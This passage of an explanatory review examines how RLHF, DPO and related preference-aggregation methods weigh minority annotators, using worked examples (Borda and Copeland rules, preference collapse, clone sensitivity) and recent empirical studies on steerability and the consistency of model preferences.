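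This pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising a total and also depends on what people value. If the annotators care about the overall mix of replies, and being shut out is far worse for a camp than being a minority, the best policy can include both answers. For example, if each camp's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its share of the replies, the best mix is 70/30.

### When sources also disagree about the facts

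Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the people whose values are combined agree on probabilities, which people rarely do. Suppose two charities, A and B, share an AI system that will divide a joint donation between them. Each charity values the whole donation at 10, half of it at 7 and none of it at 0. A thinks there is an 80% chance that inflation will rise next quarter, and B thinks there is a 20% chance.

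Suppose someone proposes that charity A should get everything if inflation rises and charity B should get everything if it doesn't. Each charity thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so each values the proposal at 8 and prefers it to an equal split. If the system gives the charities equal weight and uses a single set of beliefs, such as a 50% chance that inflation rises, it values the proposal at 5 and the split at 7. It therefore rejects the proposal, even though both charities prefer it.

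To accept the proposal, the system has to favor one side. Even if it adopts A's probability, it must give A's interests more than five-sixths of the weight. In a similar decision where half the donation was worth 7.9 to each charity, A's interests would need more than 98% of the weight. Having to respect every unanimous preference of this kind pushes the system toward making one person a dictator.

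In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that only dictatorial procedures can pool a group's beliefs and values separately, keep any probabilities on which everyone agrees, and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion without assuming separate pooling, provided that people's beliefs and values are varied enough.

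These theorems come closer than List and Pettit's to supporting the claim that coherence silences dissent, because they don't require the system to judge its questions one by one. But they still depend on a doubtful demand, that the group respect unanimity even when people disagree about the relevant probabilities. The charities agree on the proposal only because they disagree about inflation, and at least one of them is badly wrong about its chances. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) require the group to respect unanimity only when people agree on those probabilities. The group can then average both beliefs and values without making anyone a dictator, but it will sometimes refuse a deal that all its sources want.

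### Weights that follow predictions

In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell do the opposite: they allow the sources to make their deal and give up the fixed weights. They ask which policies are Pareto optimal when each source judges by its own beliefs, meaning that no other policy would look better to one source without looking worse to another.

They found that such a policy shifts influence towards sources whose predictions come true. The system multiplies each source's starting weight by the probability that source gave to everything observed so far. It then maximises the weighted sum of the sources' interests, assessing each source's interests by that source's own beliefs.

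Suppose the charities start with equal weights, and A continues to give each quarterly rise in inflation a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.2, whatever happened in earlier quarters. If inflation keeps rising, their weights change like this:

| Rises observed | Probability A gave | Probability B gave | Weight of A to B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
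| Two | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Five | 0.328 | 0.0003 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

After one rise, giving A the whole donation scores 8 and splitting it scores 7, so the system does what the charities' deal required. The shift can also reverse. If inflation fails to rise in the third quarter, the ratio drops from 16 to 1 back to 4 to 1.

Ordinary learning also moves a system towards the beliefs of accurate forecasters, as in the 82% example. But here B loses influence over values as well. Suppose that after two rises the system has to choose between funding a school, which A prefers, and a clinic, which B prefers. Although inflation has no bearing on this choice, the system will fund the clinic only if B cares more than 16 times as much as A.

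If B understood that it was staking its say over schools and clinics on its inflation forecasts, it lost a fair bet, which is no more suppression than losing a fair vote. B began as half of the inputs and now has 6% of the weight, which looks like suppression if we count only influence. But both charities would have chosen the policy beforehand, because each expected its own influence to grow. The rule was the same for both, and A would have lost just as much if inflation had fallen twice. A system that went back to equal weights each quarter would also have to abandon the donation deal, which each charity preferred to an equal split.

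Without that agreement, the defence fails. Being wrong about inflation is no evidence of being wrong about schools, so only B's consent could justify the loss. Annotators who pick the better of two answers give no such consent, and they usually don't state probabilities that later events could test. If a developer gave them less say over values because their predictions about other things had failed, that would be suppression. The developer could instead guarantee every source a minimum weight, but the sources would then miss some deals that all of them would have accepted.

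## How preference training weighs disagreement

Dissenting picks can gain or lose influence at three points in preference training, although it has nothing like the charities' shifting weights. The first is when a developer combines several people's picks into a label, the second is when the reward model turns labels into scores, and the third is when the last stage of training turns scores into a policy.

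### Labels

Suppose ten annotators compare two answers and seven pick the first. The developer can store a hard label, which records only that the first answer won, or a soft label, which records the 70–30 split. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats this as a choice between ways of voting, because people can disagree on a subjective question without anyone being wrong. Some teams also weight annotators by their estimated reliability. If a team estimates reliability from agreement with other annotators, those who consistently hold minority views get less weight.

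Coyne distinguishes between the roles that annotators can play. Hard labels suit annotators who stand in for the designers or give evidence about a fact, but not those whose choices are meant to show what a community thinks.

Soft labels don't protect dissent by themselves. In the hate-speech experiments of *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a classifier trained on soft labels did not do significantly better on disputed posts. Another classifier, which learned each annotator's judgments separately, favored the majority even more, perhaps because it averaged its simulated annotators' judgments to produce an answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels had more effect on where predictions matched the annotators' judgments than on how closely they matched overall.

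### The reward model's voting rule

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that the chance of someone preferring y to z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 0.85 means 70%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make people's actual picks most probable, which is the same as minimising this loss:

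Loss = −Σ P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here P(y, z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and the sum covers every pair of answers in both orders. If all annotators shared one set of scores and departed from them only by chance, minimising the loss would recover those scores. If they really disagree, training still produces one score per answer, so it has to combine their views.

It does so by the Borda rule, which ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival across all voters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) states this theorem for RLHF when annotators differ in ways the reward model can't see. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a separate free score for every answer, and a loss that reaches its minimum at finite scores. If all pairs appear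 equally often, the proof takes three steps:

1. Raise r(y) a little. For each rival z, the loss changes in proportion to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted share minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum, these changes cancel out. So if we add up y's actual shares against all its rivals, which gives its Borda score, we get the same total as for its predicted shares.
3. Add ½ to both totals, as if y also tied with itself. The predicted total is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers. This function is the same for every answer and always rises with t, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward, and vice versa.

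The reward model therefore correctly reflects how often each answer is preferred overall, but it can be wrong about which of two answers most annotators prefer. Suppose the question about the doctor has three possible answers: "never" (A), "only in rare cases" (B) and "whenever it spares suffering" (C). Suppose also that 60% of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

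| | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda score | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, even though 60% of the annotators prefer A to B. Solving the equations gives scores of 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

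This outcome gives the minority its first choice and the majority its second. The 60% who disagree with the system about A and B are the dissenting sources, but they are not suppressed, because their picks counted as much as anyone else's.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, also follows the Borda rule. They are more critical of the rule's tendency to favour compromise. In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The Borda rule chooses medium, although either long or short summaries would satisfy users more on average.

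Shirali and colleagues found something similar in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. When they estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, the Borda rule put "not too likely" first, though each group ranked it second or third. The average of the groups' scores put "not at all likely" first. But developers can't just switch to the average, because the researchers prove that it can't be calculated from anonymous comparisons, which show how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly.

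### Majority labels

If the developer replaces every split with the majority's pick before training, each share in the table becomes 1 or 0, and an answer's Borda score becomes the number of rivals it beats by majority. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is the Copeland rule. A now has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A gets the highest reward. People's preferences are the same as before, but the top answer is different because the developer dropped the record of the 40% who ranked A last.

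Xiao, Shi and colleagues consider this an improvement. A beats every rival by majority, and many voting theorists think such an option should always win, which the Borda rule doesn't guarantee. Both rules treat annotators equally, so a developer could defend either as a fair vote.

Majority labels erase how close the vote was. Suppose there are only two answers, and 60% of raters prefer A while 40% prefer B. With soft labels, which record those shares, the split produces a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With majority labels, it produces the same data as a unanimous vote for A. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best, and the gap's size depends on when training stops or how heavily the developer penalises large scores. The 40% have no effect on the gap, so their dissent is suppressed even if A deserved to win.

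Often only one person judges each comparison, so there is no majority to record. Xiao, Shi and colleagues point out that a second judge would double the cost. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. With one judge per comparison, the share of judges who prefer a given answer is always 1 or 0, so ordinary training follows the Copeland rule on the recorded choices. The researchers call this agreement with majority principles in practice "largely incidental".

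Asking one person per comparison keeps more of the dissent than asking several and storing the majority's pick. If a different randomly chosen annotator judged each pair in the example, A would win both its contests 36% of the time and B would win both of its 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the picks would form a cycle and all three answers would get equal rewards. Across many similar prompts, the minority would supply about 40% of the picks between A and B, and a reward model that generalises across prompts could learn the split.

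### Amplification

The last step turns scores into behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of an answer is:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β r(y))

Here π_base is the policy of the model before this step, and β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. (Many papers use β for the penalty on moving away from the starting model, which is the inverse of this one.)

In the original doctor case, 70% prefer "never" and 30% prefer "sometimes". The gap in reward is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so training multiplies the starting model's odds of "never" over "sometimes" by (7/3)^β. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often. With β = 1, the odds become 7 to 3, and the model matches the annotators. With β = 5, they are about 69 to 1, so the model answers "never" 98.6% of the time. With β = 10, they are about 4,800 to 1, which gives the earlier figure of one reply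 in 5,000. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use settings equivalent to a β between 10 and 100.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51/49 split is enough to make a model give only the majority's answer. This happens even when the reward model's scores represent people's preferences perfectly. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't correct the training objective.

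They also show that β = 1 is not enough to match the annotators unless the starting model is even-handed. The table shows how often the final model says "sometimes" when 30% of annotators prefer that answer:

| Starting model says "sometimes" | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 50% of the time | 30% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 90% of the time | 79% | 12% | 0.2% |

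When β is small, how often the model's replies reflect the minority's preference depends mainly on the text the model learned from before any annotator saw it. Most replies can even reflect the minority's preference. When β is large, the preference of most annotators prevails almost regardless of that earlier training.

Starting models rarely give two particular texts similar probabilities. Xiao, Li and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model often gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward model's split was much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra word makes a text less probable. This makes the result weaker evidence about viewpoints, because there are thousands of ways to phrase "sometimes", and one of them can be far less probable than a short "never"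 even if the view itself isn't rare.

Amplification favours the answer with the highest score, which under the Borda rule may be a compromise rather than the majority's first choice. In the example with three answers and soft labels, training with β = 10 from a starting model that favours no answer would yield a model that produces B about 95% of the time and A, the first choice of 60% of the annotators, less than 5% of the time.

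### Duplicates and shared parameters

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with, and annotators don't choose those. The model itself usually generates them, and it may produce the same answer many times in slightly different words. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-duplicates.

In the example, suppose the model writes B in four different ways, and annotators have no preference among them. A beats each version of B, and also C, by 60% to 40%, so its Borda score is 3.0. Each version of B gets 0.4 against A, 0.5 against each of the other three versions and 1 against C, for a total of 2.9. A now has the highest score, though nobody's opinion has changed. The four versions of B together may still make up more of the replies than A, unless β is very large. Extra versions of C would instead widen B's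 lead, because all annotators prefer B to C but only 60% prefer A to C.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of users in which raising a third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% is enough to switch the top answer. More data would not help, since the switch happens even with unlimited comparisons.

The proposed remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble others. But Halpern and colleagues note that someone must then decide which answers count as similar. If a developer's measure treated "never" and "only in rare cases" as versions of the same answer, it would give both less weight, and the people who care about the difference would have no say in whether the two were grouped together.

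So far, each answer's score could be set independently. A real reward model calculates all its scores from one set of parameters, and this can override even a unanimous preference. As an extreme case, suppose a reward model must score each answer in proportion to its length. Every annotator ranks a 300-word answer first, a 20-word answer second and a 50-word answer third. In two of the three comparisons, the preferred answer is much longer, so training makes scores increase with length. The model then scores the 50-word answer above the 20-word one, although every annotator preferred the 20-word answer.

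Real reward models take account of far more than length, but the problem remains. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, reports that reward models which add up weighted features can violate both unanimous preferences and a consistent majority ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work extended the failure on unanimity to richer kinds of model. These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. The people overruled needn't be a minority, because anyone who prefers something that the parameters capture badly will lose influence. In the example with lengths, this happened to everyone.

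### Averaging people's values

A developer could instead learn each person's values separately and then average them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) did this with more than 18 million comparisons made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website. Visitors to the site choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when it must harm one group or another. The system gave each person weights for features such as the age of those at risk. The car would add up each option's features, using the average of everyone's weights, and choose the option with the higher total.

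Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a simple version with two camps whose members agree among themselves. They found that the minority wins less than its share of the disputes, and that its losses grow as the camps move apart. If dilemmas vary evenly in every direction, their formula gives these results for a minority of 30%:

| Dilemmas on which the camps disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
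|---|---|
| 17% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 25.8% |
| 83% | 12.5% |
| 94% | 4.3% |

Opposing weights partly cancel when they are averaged. Suppose a 70% majority gives saving pedestrians a weight of +1 and the other 30% give it −1. The average is 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4. If nothing else is at stake, the car saves the pedestrians every time, as it would with a weight of +1, so the minority's values don't change any of its decisions.

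The minority does worse when the camps can lie, because the majority can adjust its reported weights just enough to cancel out whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome, where neither camp could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the camps are nearly opposite and similar in size, there is no stable outcome.

Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its 30% share of the disputes. But it would lose every dispute if the whole population voted on each dilemma separately. Using one set of weights for all the dilemmas makes the car's decisions more coherent, and here it also gives dissenters more influence than separate votes would. Following one randomly chosen person would let the minority win 30% of the disputes on average, though Feffer and colleagues doubt that people would accept leaving such decisions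 to chance.

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's picks and never estimates a set of weights for each person, so these figures don't apply to it directly.

### One question or several

The drop from 30% to 1.4% in the doctor's case happens on a single question, so it comes from optimizing for one score, not from making answers coherent across questions.

Giving each answer a single score imposes a kind of coherence, because scores form a ranking and a ranking can't contain a cycle. But this doesn't have to reduce anyone's influence. In Condorcet's cycle, with three equal camps, every answer has the same Borda score, so a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time would keep doing so, whatever the value of β. In the example with A, B and C, the majority's preferences already formed a consistent ranking with A on top, so putting B first didn't resolve any inconsistency.

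Optimising a score can even make a model less coherent. Majorities of the 101 annotators found a draft answer accurate and safe but didn't want the chatbot to give it. If a developer trains an even-handed starting model on these three questions separately, using soft labels, and a user asks each question in a new conversation, the three replies contradict one another about 49% of the time with β = 1. With β = 10, the minority on each question has almost no influence left, and the replies contradict one another 99.7% of the time.

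## What tests of trained models show about minority views and consistency

The calculations for the doctor's case assume that training reaches its theoretical optimum, which real training may never do. Some researchers have controlled the mix of feedback used to train models and measured how far the models still reflected the less favoured views. Others have tested whether models' stated preferences are consistent with each other. To find out whether consistency reduces dissenters' influence, researchers would have to measure both in the same models.

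The earliest evidence came from studies in 2023 and 2024 that put opinion survey questions to language models. According to *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), these studies found that RLHF concentrated the models' answers on a few options. Those models are now several generations old. Many training decisions also shape a finished model, so it is hard to tell which of them narrowed its answers.

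### Feedback from different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on different selections of these ratings, mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results.

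Models differed slightly depending on which group's ratings they were trained on. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters was 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Members of the same group also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings was already combining different views.

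These scores don't show which group's model was better. Conservative and Black participants rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. A model trained on their ratings might suit them well and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini, which applied a single standard to every model. The researchers found 85% agreement between its scores and human experts, but that doesn't show whether each group of raters would have agreed with the experts.

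The treatment of disagreement had larger effects. The table shows how much training reduced the toxicity score under five ways of handling answers that several people had rated:

| What the researchers kept | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

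Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than keeping only the majority's. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings for only 1,761 answers. Having less data probably hurt the last method most, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike the majority's rating, an average still reflects the view of a single rater out of three who found an answer very toxic.

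Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and weakens alignment. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. They measured how toxic the models were but didn't check whether those trained on majority ratings had moved further from the outvoted raters' views than from everyone else's.

Other technical choices affected how much the model learned from any of the raters. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, which compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt, reduced it by only 0.020. Choosing the second method here would have given all the raters less influence, including those in the majority.

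### More than one acceptable answer

Annotators who have to pick one answer can't report that they would also have accepted another. *Hidden Consensus*, a study in Malaysia, let people judge each response separately, and more than one response often reached the majority threshold. Even the date of independence can have two good answers there: 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

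Twenty participants judged AI models' responses to 107 prompts, with three responses and three judges per prompt. This produced 321 "preference events", each consisting of one person's judgments on one prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges.

The 79% could come entirely from participants' readiness to say yes. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or about 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted any given response about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses accepted by a majority. A stricter count gives a similar result. All three judges accepted the same two or more responses on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% if they had chosen at random.

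The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in different approaches. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a response with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between the national language and business habits. But the models tended to hedge on sensitive topics, so their responses were sometimes much alike, and a judge could accept two similar responses without seeing merit in different approaches.

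A sample this small can show that some prompts have several answers that most judges accept, and that a single label hides all but one. It can't show how common this is in Malaysia, let alone in the datasets that companies use, and collecting more prompts from the same 20 people wouldn't help much. The prompts also came from topics on which Malaysians were likely to differ. The researchers didn't train a model, so they couldn't see whether the discarded answers would have disappeared from its replies.

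### Lost, or only no longer the default

A chatbot that answers "never" to the question about the doctor might still serve the 30% who prefer "sometimes", as long as it can reason from their point of view when they ask it to. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training removes this ability or only changes the default answer. (Post-training covers RLHF, DPO and other training that follows a model's initial learning from text.)

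They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural divide such as individualism and collectivism. There were six of these divides. For each one, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, using about 220 questions, and then tested it on new ones. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 after the simplest kind of training, in which the model learns to copy the chosen answers:

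| | Before training | After one-sided training | After retraining to recognise both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side when the prompt doesn't specify one | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Can tell which answer belongs to each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After one-sided training, the model chose the trained side even when the prompt told it to choose the other. On most of the questions where it failed to follow this instruction, it also failed when asked only to identify which answer expressed the other view, so these failures were rarely refusals.

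The last column shows that the loss was reversible. After some extra practice at matching answers to viewpoints, the trained models could again take either side, and their defaults mostly stayed the same. The researchers caution that the practice questions resembled the test questions, which may account for some of the recovery. Several models had also nearly stopped producing the letters A and B that the test relied on. The recovery was just as strong in the five retrained models that still gave those letters at least half the probability.

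Multiple-choice tests also exaggerate the loss. When the models were told to argue for the untrained side in writing, another model rated their answers on a scale from 4 for neutral to 7 for full agreement with that side. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. At one stage, the models followed instructions to take each side on fewer than 1% of the multiple-choice questions, yet their written answers still leaned toward whichever side the prompt requested. Prompting can therefore recover a good part of the lost perspective when the model writes freely, but almost none when it must choose between two options.

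Developers can apparently train a model to consistently favor one side of a question without removing its ability to take the other. After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time, even under the weakest training pressure. Under that pressure it could still take either side on more than 80% of questions, compared with fewer than 25% under the strongest. Developers would have to test both the model's default and its ability to take either side.

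All this training was one-sided, so there were no dissenters in the data. Dierking and colleagues then repeated the RLHF experiment with some of the labels reversed. Here β measures, as before, how hard training pushes toward high scores:

| Labels favouring the trained side | Questions on which the model favours that side, β = 5 | The same, β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
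| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under strong pressure, dissent in a quarter of the labels made no difference, because the reward model had already generalised from the majority and scored the majority's side higher on most questions, including new ones. A nearly even split did make a difference, because the reward model then hardly distinguished between the two answers.

These values of β aren't comparable with those in the doctor's case. The reward models had little training, so their scores differed by at most 0.5, and often by around 0.1, whereas the scores for "never" and "sometimes" differed by 0.85. With a gap of 0.1, β would have to be about 85 to have the same effect as β = 10 in the doctor's case.

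The results also don't show that the dissenting quarter got less than its share. The percentages count the questions on which one answer was more likely than the other, so a model that gave the dissenters' answer in a quarter of its replies to each question would count as favouring the majority 100% of the time. The reversed labels were also scattered at random, whereas real dissenters might agree with the majority about work and disagree about family. To measure suppression in the sense of lost influence, the researchers would have had to report how often the model gave each answer.

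In the free-text results from RLHF, stronger optimisation (a higher β) moved the default further toward the trained side, as the theory predicts. But the loss of steerability, the ability to take a requested side, depended more on how long training lasted than on β. The models trained with β = 10 ended up less steerable than those trained with β = 1,000. This suggests that something besides the amplification of small differences in score weakened the untrained perspective in these models.

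### Whether models' preferences are consistent

The hypothesis about coherence also depends on models having consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that they increasingly do. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

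The researchers also used some of the model's choices to give each outcome a number, its utility, and used these numbers to predict its other choices. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, whose values were also more alike. The researchers suspect the values were more alike because these models learned from much of the same text.

Consistency and similarity therefore increased together, roughly as one would expect if consistency reduced variety. But the similarity was between models, and it doesn't show how much weight any model gave to the different people whose judgments it had learned from. Both also increased with capability, so neither necessarily caused the other.

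Critics have objected that such answers may depend on the wording or layout of the questions. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose whichever option came first. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B did this less, and GPT-4o hardly did it at all. Mazeika and colleagues guarded against this by asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers, but this method makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between all the options. Part of the apparent growth in consistency may therefore come from larger models answering less by position, but that wouldn't explain why their preferences are so consistent.

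The basic finding has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy, and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. Size no longer seemed to matter much, as the small Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6% and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.4%. As the title suggests, however, a preference a model shows in a questionnaire may not motivate what it does elsewhere.

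Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, think this sort of test is too easy, because predicting choices from a fixed list says little about how a model will treat new cases. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers slightly cleaner air to a new stadium, for example, it should also prefer much cleaner air to the stadium. The researchers compared every version with 30 other outcomes and counted how often a model's support never dropped on the way up the ladder:

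| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Consistency didn't increase steadily with size, and the smallest model did better with reasoning than the largest did without it. The test is harsh, since a single small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. AI models also wrote the ladders and did much of the checking, so a tested model could look incoherent merely because its standard for improvement differed from theirs. Still, the results suggest that models' preferences are easy to predict within a familiar set of questions but don't extend very reliably beyond it.

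### Several orderings in one model

Inconsistency might also be a sign that several viewpoints have survived inside a model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compare a model to the voters in Condorcet's cycle and suggest that the model may use one consistent ranking for some replies and a different one for others.

Researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four topics, using four wordings of the question and presenting each pair in both orders. One topic was the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such inconsistencies remained when the researchers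 analyzed each wording and order separately, so they weren't just effects of the prompt.

This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues having found almost no cycles, because the new test is stricter. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. These choices contain no cycle, but they don't fit a single ranking with random noise, under which A would beat C at least 80% of the time. The topics also differed, and it is harder to rank the people in a Moral Machine dilemma than to rank a pet parrot against a change in the law.

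Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings best explained each model's choices. For the moral dilemmas, the estimate was one for Gemma 4 31B, almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and between two and three for human answers. If each ranking came from a different set of authors or annotators, making a model consistent could mean dropping some of their views.

Models' answers to questions of fact also took several rankings to explain, which weakens this interpretation. It took almost five to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities had more people. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the extra rankings probably reflect different ways of guessing. The moral rankings could have a similar origin. The researchers say only that models behave as if they had several sets of preferences, and they didn't trace any ranking to the people it might have come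 from.

A single consistent ranking may be a compromise, like those the Borda rule produces, so it doesn't prove that anyone lost influence. To tell a compromise from the suppression of one camp, a researcher would need to know what each camp wanted.

None of these studies tests whether changing a model's consistency changes how much influence its dissenting sources keep. The results on reasoning suggest that researchers could test this by training a model on a known 70/30 split over several linked questions, then comparing the minority's share of the replies with reasoning on and off. Reasoning may affect the replies in other ways, so they would also need a second method of changing consistency, such as rewarding the model for compatible answers. There is evidence that training can make a perspective hard to elicit and that models' preferences are fairly consistent, but no experiment like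 this has established a connection between the two.

### Other explanations for missing views

Training often makes a model's output less varied, even on tasks that don't involve values. Nie and colleagues cite research finding that RLHF reduces variety across many tasks and that people who write with a model's help produce more similar texts. The process that leads a model to open every story the same way could also make its opinions more uniform, although similar stories are not themselves a suppression of dissent.

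The experiments on post-training fit this explanation in one respect. Each model was trained once toward each side, and whichever side the training opposed became harder to reach, even if the model had favoured it at the start. A majority view would presumably become harder to reach too if the training labels went against it.

Another possibility is that the annotators were unrepresentative. A model can then miss a common view because few of the people who held it took part. The group differences that Ali and colleagues found show that changing the raters changes the model, even without pressure toward consistency.

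How much is missing depends on how varied people's wishes are. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written by people in 75 countries. Only truthfulness appeared in close to half of them (49%), and most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included.

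People who write 40 words will leave out most of their values, so not mentioning a value doesn't mean they oppose it. But the respondents did contradict one another on some matters, such as how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked. An annotator who only picks the better of two answers can't make that distinction, so a developer may never learn from the feedback that a minority would be content with a different default as long as the model could depart from it on request.

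The model's existing leanings are another explanation, and there is direct evidence for it. Dierking and colleagues also used questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans took opposite sides. Before any training in the experiment, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions. A conservative might reasonably feel that such a model ignores people like them, but the experiment's training data can't have caused that.

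Weak training may not overcome a model's original leanings even when annotators are unanimous. In the RLHF experiments with β = 10, the models finished on the side they had originally favoured in four of the six cultural divides, regardless of which side all the labels supported. By then the models gave both permitted answers little probability, so the exact percentages are unreliable. A company that saw this pattern in its own model could easily blame its method of combining people's votes, when the votes had barely affected the model.

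The source of the leanings is harder to identify. They may come from the text a model first learned from, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is the source of the values that large models share. But researchers often start from models that have already had some post-training. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, was a finished OpenAI product before the experiments began, so its initial preferences could partly reflect the judgments of earlier annotators.

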